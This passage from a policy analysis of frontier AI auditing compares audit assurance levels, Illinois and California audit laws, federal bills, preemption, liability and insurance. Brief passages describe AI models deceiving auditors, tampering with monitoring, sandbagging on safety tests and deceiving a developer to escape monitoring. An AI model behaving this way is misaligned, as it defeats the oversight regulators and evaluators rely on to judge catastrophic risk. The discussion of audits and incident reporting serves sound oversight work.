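4. Does the finding still hold? The developer has to report later changes to the model, or let the checker monitor it.

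Halden, the hypothetical company whose model helped someone make a toxin, followed its own rules. But the rules were poor and the safeguards failed, so a reward for following the rules would have gone to a dangerous developer. In Ann Doyle's case, the developer held a safety certificate, but an employee had warned in an email that nobody had tested the chatbot's answers about drug doses. No published document would have revealed that, though an interview with the employee might have.

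### Four levels of assurance

How much an audit can establish depends on how long it lasts and what the auditors can see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four "AI Assurance Levels" based on these two factors. The paper's many contributors include Ball, Weil, Ramakrishnan and Trout, who hold different views on liability, though not every contributor endorses every claim.

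| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, from the outside; a few internal documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some of a model's inner workings; samples of training and testing logs; safety records; staff | Problems in whatever they did not sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
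| 3, high | Several years | All models and training data; any system, process or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, computer hardware and unannounced inspections | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates very uncertain. As of January 2026, auditors had run early pilots only at level 1. Brundage and colleagues expected level 2 to be feasible by mid-2026 and thought the top two levels might be possible in 2027 if large investments began soon. They recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

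Level 1 auditors would probably have caught the danger in Halden's model, since a specialist could have found it within days. But they could not tell whether a company had followed its own rules, because they largely accept what the company tells them. Level 2 auditors rerun a sample of the company's tests, read the records of release decisions, and confirm that the model on sale is the one they examined. They might find the email in Doyle's case if they happened to sample the right team.

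If a legislature rewarded "an independent audit" without specifying the level, developers could therefore earn the same reward with much weaker evidence, and most would presumably buy the cheaper audit. Price should not stop a legislature from requiring a stronger audit, since a $1 million audit would cost a company with $500 million in revenue only 0.2% of it.

### A safe harbor for auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends a safe harbor, but for auditors and good-faith researchers rather than developers. An auditor is usually a small organization examining a very large one. If the auditor publishes a critical finding and the developer's share price falls, the developer might sue. An auditor that fears this may refuse to examine the riskiest systems, which most need it.

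To qualify for the proposed protection, auditors would have to test in good faith under disclosed rules, report flaws responsibly, and not misuse confidential information. The developer then could not close their accounts or win a lawsuit against them over legitimate testing. Developers could offer much of this protection by contract, without waiting for a new law.

Brundage and colleagues warn against a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm. Suppose Halden had gained immunity by passing an audit, and a separate law protected the auditor that had carelessly approved its one-day test. The families of the 150 people who died could then recover nothing from either. A legislature could avoid this by protecting auditors from suits by the companies they examine, but not from suits by people injured because an audit was careless.

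The paper takes no position on whether developers that submit to audits should be protected. It finds the case for protection strongest when users deliberately misuse a model in ways that even the best precautions could not plausibly prevent. But giving developers broad protection in exchange for a shallow audit by unqualified people "would make things worse from almost all stakeholders' perspectives."

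### What Illinois auditors will check

Illinois has since made annual independent audits compulsory through SB 315. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that this requirement takes the law significantly further than the California and New York laws on frontier developers. SB 315 takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

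The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies the audit requirement to a "large frontier developer." This is a company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 computational operations, including later fine-tuning, and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. It must hire an auditor starting January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The act sets no deadline for finishing the first audit, so the public may not see a report until well after the auditor is hired.

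The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for its work, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published under the act. The developer may require the auditor to read these on its premises and forbid it from taking notes. The act does not mention interviewing staff or testing models. An auditor could argue that it needs both, but a developer could answer that neither is a "material."

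The auditor's report must cover:

- whether the developer has substantially complied;
- any material departures from the requirements, the reasons for them, and how to improve compliance;
- the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority over safety;
- the auditors' names, methods and conflicts of interest, with the lead auditor's signature.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. It can remove trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The act gives the state's emergency management agency and attorney general access only to the redacted report, so the officials who enforce the law have no clear right to read the whole audit. Legislators apparently expected them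 to obtain some unredacted copies, though, because another section keeps any such copies in their possession secret.

### Safety or compliance?

Under SB 315, auditors mainly check whether a developer has followed its own framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including dangerous abilities, safeguards, security and risks from models it uses only internally, but the act doesn't set a minimum standard for most of them. If Halden were large enough to be covered, it could publish the same plan for a one-day test by two employees who are not biologists. An auditor who found that the test had taken place would have to report that Halden had followed its framework.

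The auditor does have one way to examine whether the model is safe. The audit covers the act's whole section on frameworks, which also bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If Halden's report stated that its model could not help anyone make a weapon, the auditor could ask what evidence Halden had. Halden would reply that it made the statement in good faith, but that is a defense only if the statement was also reasonable, and one day of testing by amateurs might not be enough to make it so.

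A developer that breaks its own framework can owe up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. This gives developers a reason to promise little, as did SB 3444, the Illinois bill that would have given them immunity. But SB 315 does not limit anyone's right to sue under other laws, so the families could still sue Halden for negligence, and the published audit might help them. The maximum fine for skipping a first audit is about what a level 2 audit would cost, so the fine alone may not persuade a developer to pay for a thorough audit.

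California regulates the auditors. Its law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires a state agency to set up a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term means an audit of the controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law, so AB 1405 is even more clearly about compliance than SB 315. The California law does not require any developer to be audited.

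To register, auditors must pay a fee and describe their services, the standards they apply and the basis for any claims that their methods are accurate. They don't have to pass an examination. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* (2026) reports that the governor's office described the state's new laws as the nation's first standards for independent AI audits. The standards in AB 1405 mainly cover how auditors behave. Auditors must follow widely recognized industry standards where suitable ones exist, but the law does not specify how safe an AI system must be.

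AB 1405 requires auditors to list what they did not assess and any material gaps in their access, which is its most useful rule for anyone deciding whether to grant a reward. An auditor who issued a certificate without assessing the chatbot's drug advice would have to disclose the omission. But the auditor gives the report to the developer, and the law does not require anyone to publish it, so Doyle might never see that disclosure.

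A June 2026 proposal from Anthropic would go further than either state. According to the California Assembly privacy committee's analysis of SB 813, evaluators would get the developer's most capable models, its unredacted risk report and reasonable answers to their questions. They would publish a review of how rigorous the report was, whether the redactions were appropriate, and whether they disagreed with its estimate of the risk. Such an evaluator could criticize Halden's test as inadequate, as well as confirm that it had happened.

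### The Gujarat experiment

Even a good mandate achieves little if auditors want to please the companies that hire them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the best evidence on this problem, from a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, heavily polluting factories there had been required to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban firms that filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

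The experiment covered 473 plants and randomly placed about half of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to do the work properly.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks, without warning the plants or the auditors.
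- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 for each audit, while the least accurate quarter earned about $700.

To check auditors' reports under the old system, the engineers also repeated readings at some of the plants still under it. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for fine particles from boilers, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

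Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from using more honest firms. About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were polluting 0.21 standard deviations less on average, and the dirtiest plants had made the largest cuts.

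Some false reporting continued. Under the new rules, 39% of the auditors' readings for fine particles were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings. The researchers introduced all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed, although other evidence in the study suggests that paying for accuracy helped.

### Would it work for AI auditors?

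In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays its auditor, the same arrangement that failed in Gujarat. SB 315 forbids financial interests between the two companies and payments that depend on the audit's result. But the auditor still has a reason to please the developer to win next year's contract, and unlike Gujarat, Illinois doesn't make developers change auditors after a few years. AB 1405 bars people from negotiating for a job with a company while they are auditing it. An early draft would also have made auditors wait 12 months after an audit before taking such a job, but the legislature dropped that rule.

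Brundage and colleagues think that companies should eventually stop paying their own auditors, and would require this at level 3. Insurers, regulators or a levy on the industry could pay instead. Illinois could adapt SB 315, which already charges large frontier developers a share of the state's cost of running the law. The legislature could add the cost of audits to that charge and let the agency hire the auditors.

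Random assignment would be harder because there are few auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the organizations specializing in frontier AI safety evaluation have only a few hundred full-time staff between them. It would also be hard to limit an auditor's dependence on one client. Other industries often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An auditor with no other business would need at least seven clients of equal size to stay below 15%, and there may not be seven frontier developers willing to hire it. A public agency that assigned the work could at least remove auditors' fear of losing a client over an unfavorable report.

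Repeating a random sample of the work is probably the easiest part of the Gujarat scheme to copy. There, the engineers could return to the same chimney and measure the same pollutant. In AI, a second team could rerun the same tests on the same version of the model, if the developer had kept it. The team could not rerun a judgment about whether a framework was adequate, but it could reach its own judgment from the same evidence. If qualified auditors often disagreed, that would be a reason not to base a large legal reward on any one auditor's opinion.

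Gujarat's plants also had reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of them in the year before the experiment. A frontier developer in Illinois would face a fine that it could easily afford, so honest auditing might improve conduct less there than it did in Gujarat, unless customers or courts also reacted to the audits.

### What safety tests can measure

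Even an honest auditor needs a good way to measure safety. Tests of a model come closer to this than management standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, which certify only a company's processes. But the tests are still a weak basis for a broad reward, for several reasons.

Outside tests cover few risks. Brundage and colleagues report that outside evaluators with access to private information concentrate on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats and on deception. Doyle's question about a sedative falls outside these categories, so a certificate based on such tests should not affect her claim. Under Minnesota's bill, the certificate would not affect it, because the bill limits protection to the risks that a certifier has verified.

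It is also easier for a test to show that a model is dangerous than to show that it is safe. One expert who gets a usable recipe for a toxin out of the model proves that it is dangerous, but if ten experts fail, an eleventh might still succeed with a better method. Brundage and colleagues give a suitably modest example of a conclusion for a level 1 audit, in which auditors who tested a system from the outside for three weeks found no evidence that it could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A court should not treat that finding as proof that the system was safe.

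Results can become misleading within days or weeks, because a developer may retrain a model, change its hidden instructions or loosen a filter. The paper therefore proposes that each certificate specify the version and safety settings it covers and lapse when these change materially. But experts have not agreed on how large a change should count. If every small update ended the protection, developers would put off updates, including those that fix safety problems. But a developer could weaken its safeguards and keep its certificate if only the release of a new model ended the protection.

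If a test score determines who gets a reward, developers have a reason to train their models on the test questions or similar ones, which raises the score without making the models safer. Auditors can reduce this by keeping the questions private, but secrecy conflicts with the main attraction of a safe harbor, which is certainty about what the law requires. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the standard, such as requiring that a model give no useful help with a weapon during 200 hours of expert attacks, while keeping the attacks secret.

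The model itself may also distort the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* asks auditors to look for "sandbagging," in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to avoid triggering a safety threshold. They would investigate this mainly from level 2 upward, with access to the model's inner workings.

### How many certificates would go to unsafe products?

Even a fairly accurate test can reward many unsafe products if the wrong ones apply. Suppose there are 1,000 AI products, of which 100 are unsafe. A test fails 80% of unsafe products, so the other 20% pass. It also wrongly fails 10% of safe ones. The share of certificates that go to unsafe products is

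(U × 0.2) / (U × 0.2 + S × 0.9)

where U and S are the numbers of unsafe and safe products whose developers apply.

If developers submit all 1,000 products for certification, 20 unsafe products and 810 safe ones pass, so 2.4% of certificates go to unsafe products. If they submit all 100 unsafe products but only 180 of the 900 safe ones, the same 20 unsafe products pass but only 162 safe ones do, and the share rises to 11%. A certified product is then slightly more likely to be unsafe than one picked at random from the whole market.

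Developers that fail may also try again with another certifier. The last two rows of the table show the effect of allowing up to three attempts, assuming each attempt is independent. They overstate the effect if different certifiers miss the same flaws.

| Who applies | Attempts allowed | Unsafe products certified | Safe products certified | Share of certificates that go to unsafe products |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
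| Everyone | 1 | 20 | 810 | 2.4% |
| All unsafe products and a fifth of safe ones | 1 | 20 | 162 | 11% |
| Everyone | 3 | 49 | 899 | 5.1% |
| All unsafe products and a fifth of safe ones | 3 | 49 | 180 | 21% |

Developers of unsafe products might be more likely to apply, because protection from lawsuits is worth most to those who expect to be sued. A careful developer may decide it doesn't need the certificate, but a careless one may also stay away if it expects to fail or fears what the auditors will find. The cheaper and less intrusive the audit, the more likely unsafe products are to dominate the applications. A purchasing preference is less likely to attract developers of unsafe products in particular, because it is worth just as much to a developer that expects no lawsuits.

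Nobody knows the error rates of AI audits. Learning them from experience would take a very long time because there are few frontier developers and few catastrophes. Regulators could learn more quickly by giving auditors models with planted flaws and counting how many the auditors find. Regulators could also require certifiers to publish the number of applicants that failed, and require applicants to disclose earlier failures.

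The reward should be weaker when the check is wrong more often. If a city buys one of the 20 unsafe products that pass the test, it can cancel the contract when it discovers the mistake. If the certificate confers immunity, people injured by that product can't recover damages from the developer, even though the auditor was wrong. A rebuttable presumption falls in between, because injured people can still overcome it with evidence.

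### Spot checks, incident reports and revocation

A developer may take less care once it has its certificate. The richer developer in the earlier worked example could save $7 million by secretly doing so. If a spot check would then end its protection, worth $20 million in expected damages, the chance of a check would have to be above 35% to deter it, the same threshold as for choosing a lenient certifier. If the state checked at Gujarat's rate of 20%, it would also need a fine of more than $15 million to make cheating unprofitable, far above the maximum in SB 315.

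Spot checks on AI models can be cheap enough to run often. An inspector could open an ordinary customer account and repeat a few of the certified tests, and the developer would not know which user to treat carefully. Such an account might break the developer's terms of use, which is another reason to protect good-faith testers. Spot checks of this kind would not reveal problems with models that the developer uses only internally. For those, SB 315 relies on the developer to send the state a summary of its risk assessments, normally every three months.

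Incident reports can reveal what tests missed. SB 315 gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and lets members of the public report one too. But it defines these incidents narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. Developers must report this even if no one has been hurt, provided that it clearly increases the risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it.

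A certifier should hear about the stolen weights immediately, because the thief can remove the safeguards the certifier approved. A legislature could make reporting such near misses to the certifier a condition of keeping the reward. Revoking the reward automatically after each report would give developers a reason to stay silent, so the severe penalty should be for hiding an incident. Employees are most likely to know about an incident, and SB 315 protects those who work on critical safety risks if they report a violation or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The employee who wrote the email about drug doses would probably not qualify for this protection, since the danger was to individual patients.

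When a certificate can no longer be trusted, the state has to decide from what date to withdraw it. AB 1405 lets California remove a dishonest auditor from the registry, after giving the auditor a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal, but does not specify what happens to audits that auditor has already signed. A scheme that used those audits to grant legal protection would need a rule for when the protection ends. If a developer had changed its model since an honest audit, it would be fair to end the protection from the date of the change. If the developer had deceived the auditor, it never earned the protection, and people injured while the certificate was in force should be able to sue as if the certificate had never existed.

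## Should safety be rewarded or simply required?

During 2026 the leading AI developers began asking the US government for binding rules. In June, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for frontier models to be tested much as aircraft are. Regulators must certify an airliner's design before it can carry passengers. This certification is a condition of selling the plane, and it doesn't generally shield the maker from lawsuits. In September, OpenAI supported mandatory national requirements, four months after it disowned the immunity in Illinois's SB 3444.

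If a government can require safe conduct, it may not need to reward it. Rewards are then useful only for persuading an industry to accept the rules and for getting developers to do more than the rules require.

Anthropic's draft bill relies on requirements. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes the text, which Politico obtained in October. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine a developer and its models. An evaluator who found a catastrophic danger would have 72 hours to report it. The department could then stop the release only by persuading a federal judge, and no other agency could suspend the model.

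Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block only models that might cause at least $1 billion of damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Courts would still handle harms below that threshold. SB 3444 also had a sharp threshold, but it removed legal claims for harms above it. TechSpot's account of Anthropic's draft mentions no protection from lawsuits, but developers would gain a guarantee that the government must prove its case before stopping a release.

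### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish and follow a safety framework. They would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework was good enough. The draft contains no safe harbor for developers. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says the draft would keep common-law remedies, "including product liability claims."

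In July the two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, or H.R. 9925 (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives the number and sponsors). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations into three tiers:

- Every such developer must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious safety incidents.
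- A large developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also follow a published framework that meets federal minimum requirements. An outside auditor checks each year that it has done so.
- A very large developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must also have an IVO assess whether its precautions are adequate, at least every six months.

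Halden, the hypothetical company whose one-day test missed a dangerous ability, might fall into either of the top two tiers. If it had spent $2 billion on AI, an auditor would check only that it had followed its framework, and much would depend on how demanding the federal minimum was. If it had spent $12 billion and had the revenue to match, an IVO would have to decide whether one day of testing by amateurs was enough. Fines can reach $1 million a day for each violation, so, unlike the Illinois maximum, they could hurt a developer that was slow to comply.

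The immunity in the FRONTIER Act goes to the IVOs. If a catastrophe occurred, people harmed by a model could not sue the licensed IVO that had assessed it, except over deaths or serious injuries caused by willful misconduct. They would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and a judge would rule on any motion to dismiss before they could demand documents. The main pressure on a careless IVO would be the risk of losing its license. Brundage and colleagues wanted to protect auditors from the companies they examine, but the bill apparently doesn't protect an IVO if a developer sues over a critical report before any catastrophe has happened.

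The 150 families could still sue Halden, though the July text is less clear about this than the June draft. The July text preserves "generally applicable laws" that do not target AI developers, which should include negligence and product liability. But it also bars states from imposing any new "requirement" on developers about outside assessment, and the Supreme Court has read "requirement" in other federal statutes to cover duties created by court verdicts. A developer could therefore argue that a jury may not fault it for skipping an outside test. That argument would probably fail, and Congress could remove the doubt by restoring the June draft's sentence on common-law remedies.

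### Preemption rewards everyone

Both bills offer developers relief from state law. Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject, is the largest reward available in Washington. Unlike a safe harbor, it benefits companies without requiring them to earn it.

Suppose that following several states' rules costs Halden and its more careful rival Merrow $3 million a year each. Preempting those rules for every developer would save each company $3 million a year, regardless of how well it tests. If only developers that passed a federal assessment were exempt from the state rules, Halden would have a financial incentive to improve. California and New York already do something similar for incident reports, by letting a developer follow an approved federal standard instead of the state's.

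Federal preemption affects how an industry lobbies more than how it behaves. Companies that want one national rulebook may accept duties they would otherwise fight, so how good the bargain is depends on those duties. The White House asked for little in its legislative framework of March 20, 2026. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* describes a preference for a unified, light-touch federal approach that would preempt "cumbersome" state AI laws.

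Senators later considered a more demanding exchange, according to a Reuters report summarized in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a draft that would override state AI laws. It would also require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and it would let the government block unsafe releases. The senators had not settled who would run the tests.

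| Proposal | What developers would have to do | Which state laws it would override | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House framework, March | Few new duties | "Cumbersome" AI laws | Advice to Congress |
| Great American AI Act, June | Follow a framework and hire an IVO | Laws specifically on developing AI models, for three years | Draft, followed by the FRONTIER Act |
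| FRONTIER Act, July | Duties that grow with the developer's size | Developers' duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk, with no end date | Lapses in January 2027; Trahan is revising it |
| Senate draft, September | Take care to prevent catastrophes; accept possible blocking | State AI laws | Talks stalled in September |

Preemption under the June draft would have expired after three years. The industry would then have had to ask Congress to renew it, and Congress could have demanded better conduct in return. The FRONTIER Act covers fewer state laws but would not give Congress this leverage.

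The preemption clause could also leave a gap, because it has no delayed start, while large developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the clause's targets, which would weaken any argument states might make that the clause covers only "new" obligations and so spares existing laws.

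Critics mostly object to what states would lose. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called the June version a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum set by the states into a federal maximum, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). ARI considers the FRONTIER Act an improvement, but still opposes its preemption of state laws and points out that it gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The June draft would have protected whistleblowers from retaliation and given double back pay to those who suffered it. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, was more favorable, praising the narrower preemption and the strong auditing provisions in a statement published by Capitol Releases.

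### Congress after the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control on January 3, 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). All pending federal bills, including the FRONTIER Act, lapse that day. Trahan published a summary of an updated version of the act on November 19, with the full text to follow (Targeted News Service). In the Senate, bipartisan talks on AI safety had stalled by late September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

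Leading Democrats now talk mainly about requirements. Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer to become Senate majority leader, released a plan that includes mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for the risks their products create (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). He was answering a letter from Senator John Hickenlooper that asked both candidates for a plan on "day one." The letter calls for third-party evaluation and clear rules to hold companies accountable, and suggests a select committee on AI (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Senate Democrats are still debating how to set up guardrails quickly.

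They will need Republican help, because most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate and Democrats could hold at most 56 seats, by the estimate in Hickenlooper's letter. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described President Trump in September as still opposed to regulation, and he could veto whatever passed. The White House wants preemption, so it is likely to remain part of any deal.

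### Voluntary access that became hard to refuse

In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that created voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Developers would give the government access to their models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement, and it offers developers no legal protection in return for this access.

An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that the order amounts to licensing in practice. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The order does not formally require developers to get permission before they act, as a license would, but a developer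 that has watched a competitor lose its best models for more than two weeks will want permission anyway.

The administration's framework is a poor version of both a requirement and a reward. With a mandatory test, developers would at least know what they had to pass, and with a reward, they would know what they gained by passing. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to disclose information about the framework, so outsiders cannot judge whether it makes models safer or just gives officials a say over releases.

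The FRONTIER Act would replace some of this discretion with a procedure. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but the first order would last at most 45 days. A longer order would require written findings and face court review. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on that ground. Developers would benefit from this limit whether or not they were careful, as they would from preemption. However, an administration could probably still use export controls if it gave a different reason, such as keeping technology from foreign rivals.

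### Antitrust relief for safety cooperation

Developers have also asked for protection from antitrust law, which forbids competitors from making agreements that restrict competition. A company that delays a release for safety reasons may lose customers to one that doesn't. Companies could avoid this by all agreeing to wait, but such an agreement could be illegal.

Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work does not need to wait for one. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on September 18. The subscribers allege that the leaders' public support for slowing down AI amounted to an unlawful agreement.

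The June draft would have helped only with security. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, it would have extended until 2035 a law that lets companies share information on cyber threats without antitrust concerns. The law would cover companies warning each other about hackers, but not jointly deciding to postpone a model.

Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. The Justice Department can already tell companies whether it intends to challenge a planned arrangement, but its answer doesn't bind private plaintiffs like the subscribers. A statute could bar private lawsuits over specified exchanges, such as test methods and reports of near misses, while still allowing them over agreements on prices or release dates. Any wider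 protection should require a regulator to supervise the agreement, since companies that agree to release less can also charge more.

### The case for more liability instead

Some reformers would instead make developers easier to sue. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, has drafted model bills on strict liability and product liability for AI. Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's cosponsor, presented a draft called the CLAIM Act in October 2026. It would clarify developers' liability when their AI agents cause harm and make it easier for third parties to sue, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

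Under strict liability, Halden's victims would not have to show that a one-day test was careless. They would have to prove only that the model helped to cause the deaths. With clear product liability, Ann Doyle, who followed a chatbot's dangerous schedule for stopping a sedative, would not have to persuade a court that a chatbot is a product.

This approach also needs no official list of good practices, so it cannot lock in outdated ones as a safe harbor can. No one loses compensation because a certificate was issued by mistake. It also charges developers most where they do the most harm, whereas most rewards go to any developer that completes the required steps.

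The main weakness is that some developers cannot pay. Compulsory insurance could address this, and insurers could then charge careful developers less. In the worked example, a fair premium for full cover would be $50 million for a developer that spent nothing on care, $20 million for one that spent $5 million and $10 million for one that spent $12 million. Without insurance, the developer with only $60 million to lose would spend nothing on care. If it had to insure, it would minimize its total cost by spending $12 million on care, for a total of $22 million including the premium. It would then take as much care as its richer competitor, and any victims would be paid.

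But the insurer has to see how careful the developer is. If it charged the same premium for $5 million of care as for $12 million, the developer would save $7 million by choosing the lower amount. The insurer could make the developer bear the first part of any loss, but the extra care prevents only one accident in 50 releases, so that part would have to exceed $350 million to make the extra spending worthwhile, and the developer doesn't have that much. Insurers therefore have to judge how careful a developer is, just as certifiers do, but they have a stronger incentive to get it right because they lose money when they misjudge a client.

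### What AI insurers do

Some insurers already inspect AI systems before covering them. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has sold cover for underperforming AI products since 2018. In 2025, Armilla, a Canadian company working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, began offering cover for legal claims over errors by AI systems it has assessed. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup launched the same year, combines its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, with audits and insurance. An unsafe product may cost more to insure or be refused cover, which gives businesses a reason to improve it.

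Other insurers have been retreating from covering AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, has offered optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from ordinary business liability policies. An insurer that uses such an exclusion doesn't have to judge the risk, so it treats careful and careless developers the same.

The new insurance products mostly suit businesses that sell or use AI tools, because the tools' errors are fairly frequent and limited in cost. Insurers can learn from these claims, but not much about catastrophes, since the record contains none. Trout estimated that commercial insurers would cover at most about $20 billion for one company. A law that required more cover than anyone would sell would in effect ban frontier development. An insurer might also set premiums by checking for a certificate, in which case the box-ticking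 would happen in insurance applications instead of in court.

### What supporters of rewards can answer

The strongest argument for safe harbors over strict liability is legal certainty. Under strict liability, a developer pays for every accident, so it needn't guess what a court will consider careful. But it still can't predict how courts will assign blame when a criminal, a customer and a model all contributed, and some developers may therefore not release useful products. With a safe harbor, developers know in advance what they have to do and what they will get in return.

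Recent timetables do not support another claim made for voluntary schemes, that they move faster than compulsory ones. A California agency has until January 2028 just to decide who may verify AI systems under the state's voluntary law, and compulsory audits in Illinois start that same month. If the next Congress passed a bill identical to the FRONTIER Act in March 2027, large developers would need an auditor by March 2028. Private certifiers may update an existing standard faster than a government would, but a compulsory scheme can use them too, as the FRONTIER Act does.

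The argument that rewards may pass where requirements cannot has also become weaker. In 2026 Illinois enacted mandatory audits while its immunity bill stalled, and California's certification bill passed only after losing its legal protection. The RISE Act, which offers immunity for disclosure, had attracted no cosponsors. Preemption is the exception because it gives Republicans and the White House a reason to accept federal duties, but it is also the reward that safety groups oppose most strongly.

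Rewards have a more durable advantage in encouraging safety above the legal minimum. Legislators have to write requirements that every covered company can meet, so the requirements may leave out cheap improvements. The FRONTIER Act's test for very large developers is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has $10 billion in expected benefits and a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in harm, an expected cost of $5 billion. It would pass even if its developer refused to spend $50 million on a safeguard that halved the risk and so prevented $2.5 billion in expected harm. Full liability would give the developer a reason to buy the safeguard only if it could pay for a $500 billion disaster, which no developer can. A reward for exceeding the test could help here.

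### Requirements with rewards on top

A government can require a minimum level of care, pay developers that exceed it, and leave liability in place so that injured people keep all their claims. A careless company would still have to meet the minimum if it turned down the reward. The minimum also makes the reward cheaper. In the worked example, the poorer developer needed $7.2 million to raise its spending on care from nothing to $12 million. If the law already required it to spend $5 million, a government contract that earned it just over $5.8 million would be enough to raise its spending to $12 million.

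Trahan's two proposals would combine requirements with liability. The FRONTIER Act would set minimum duties, and the CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to recover damages when those duties proved insufficient. This is close to Shavell's recommendation. A purchasing preference or access to public data could reward developers that did more than the minimum.

Lighter supervision is another possible reward. The FRONTIER Act lets an IVO assess a less dangerous developer less often, but at least every six months. That minimum is sensible, because companies have tended to police themselves best when regulators kept watching.

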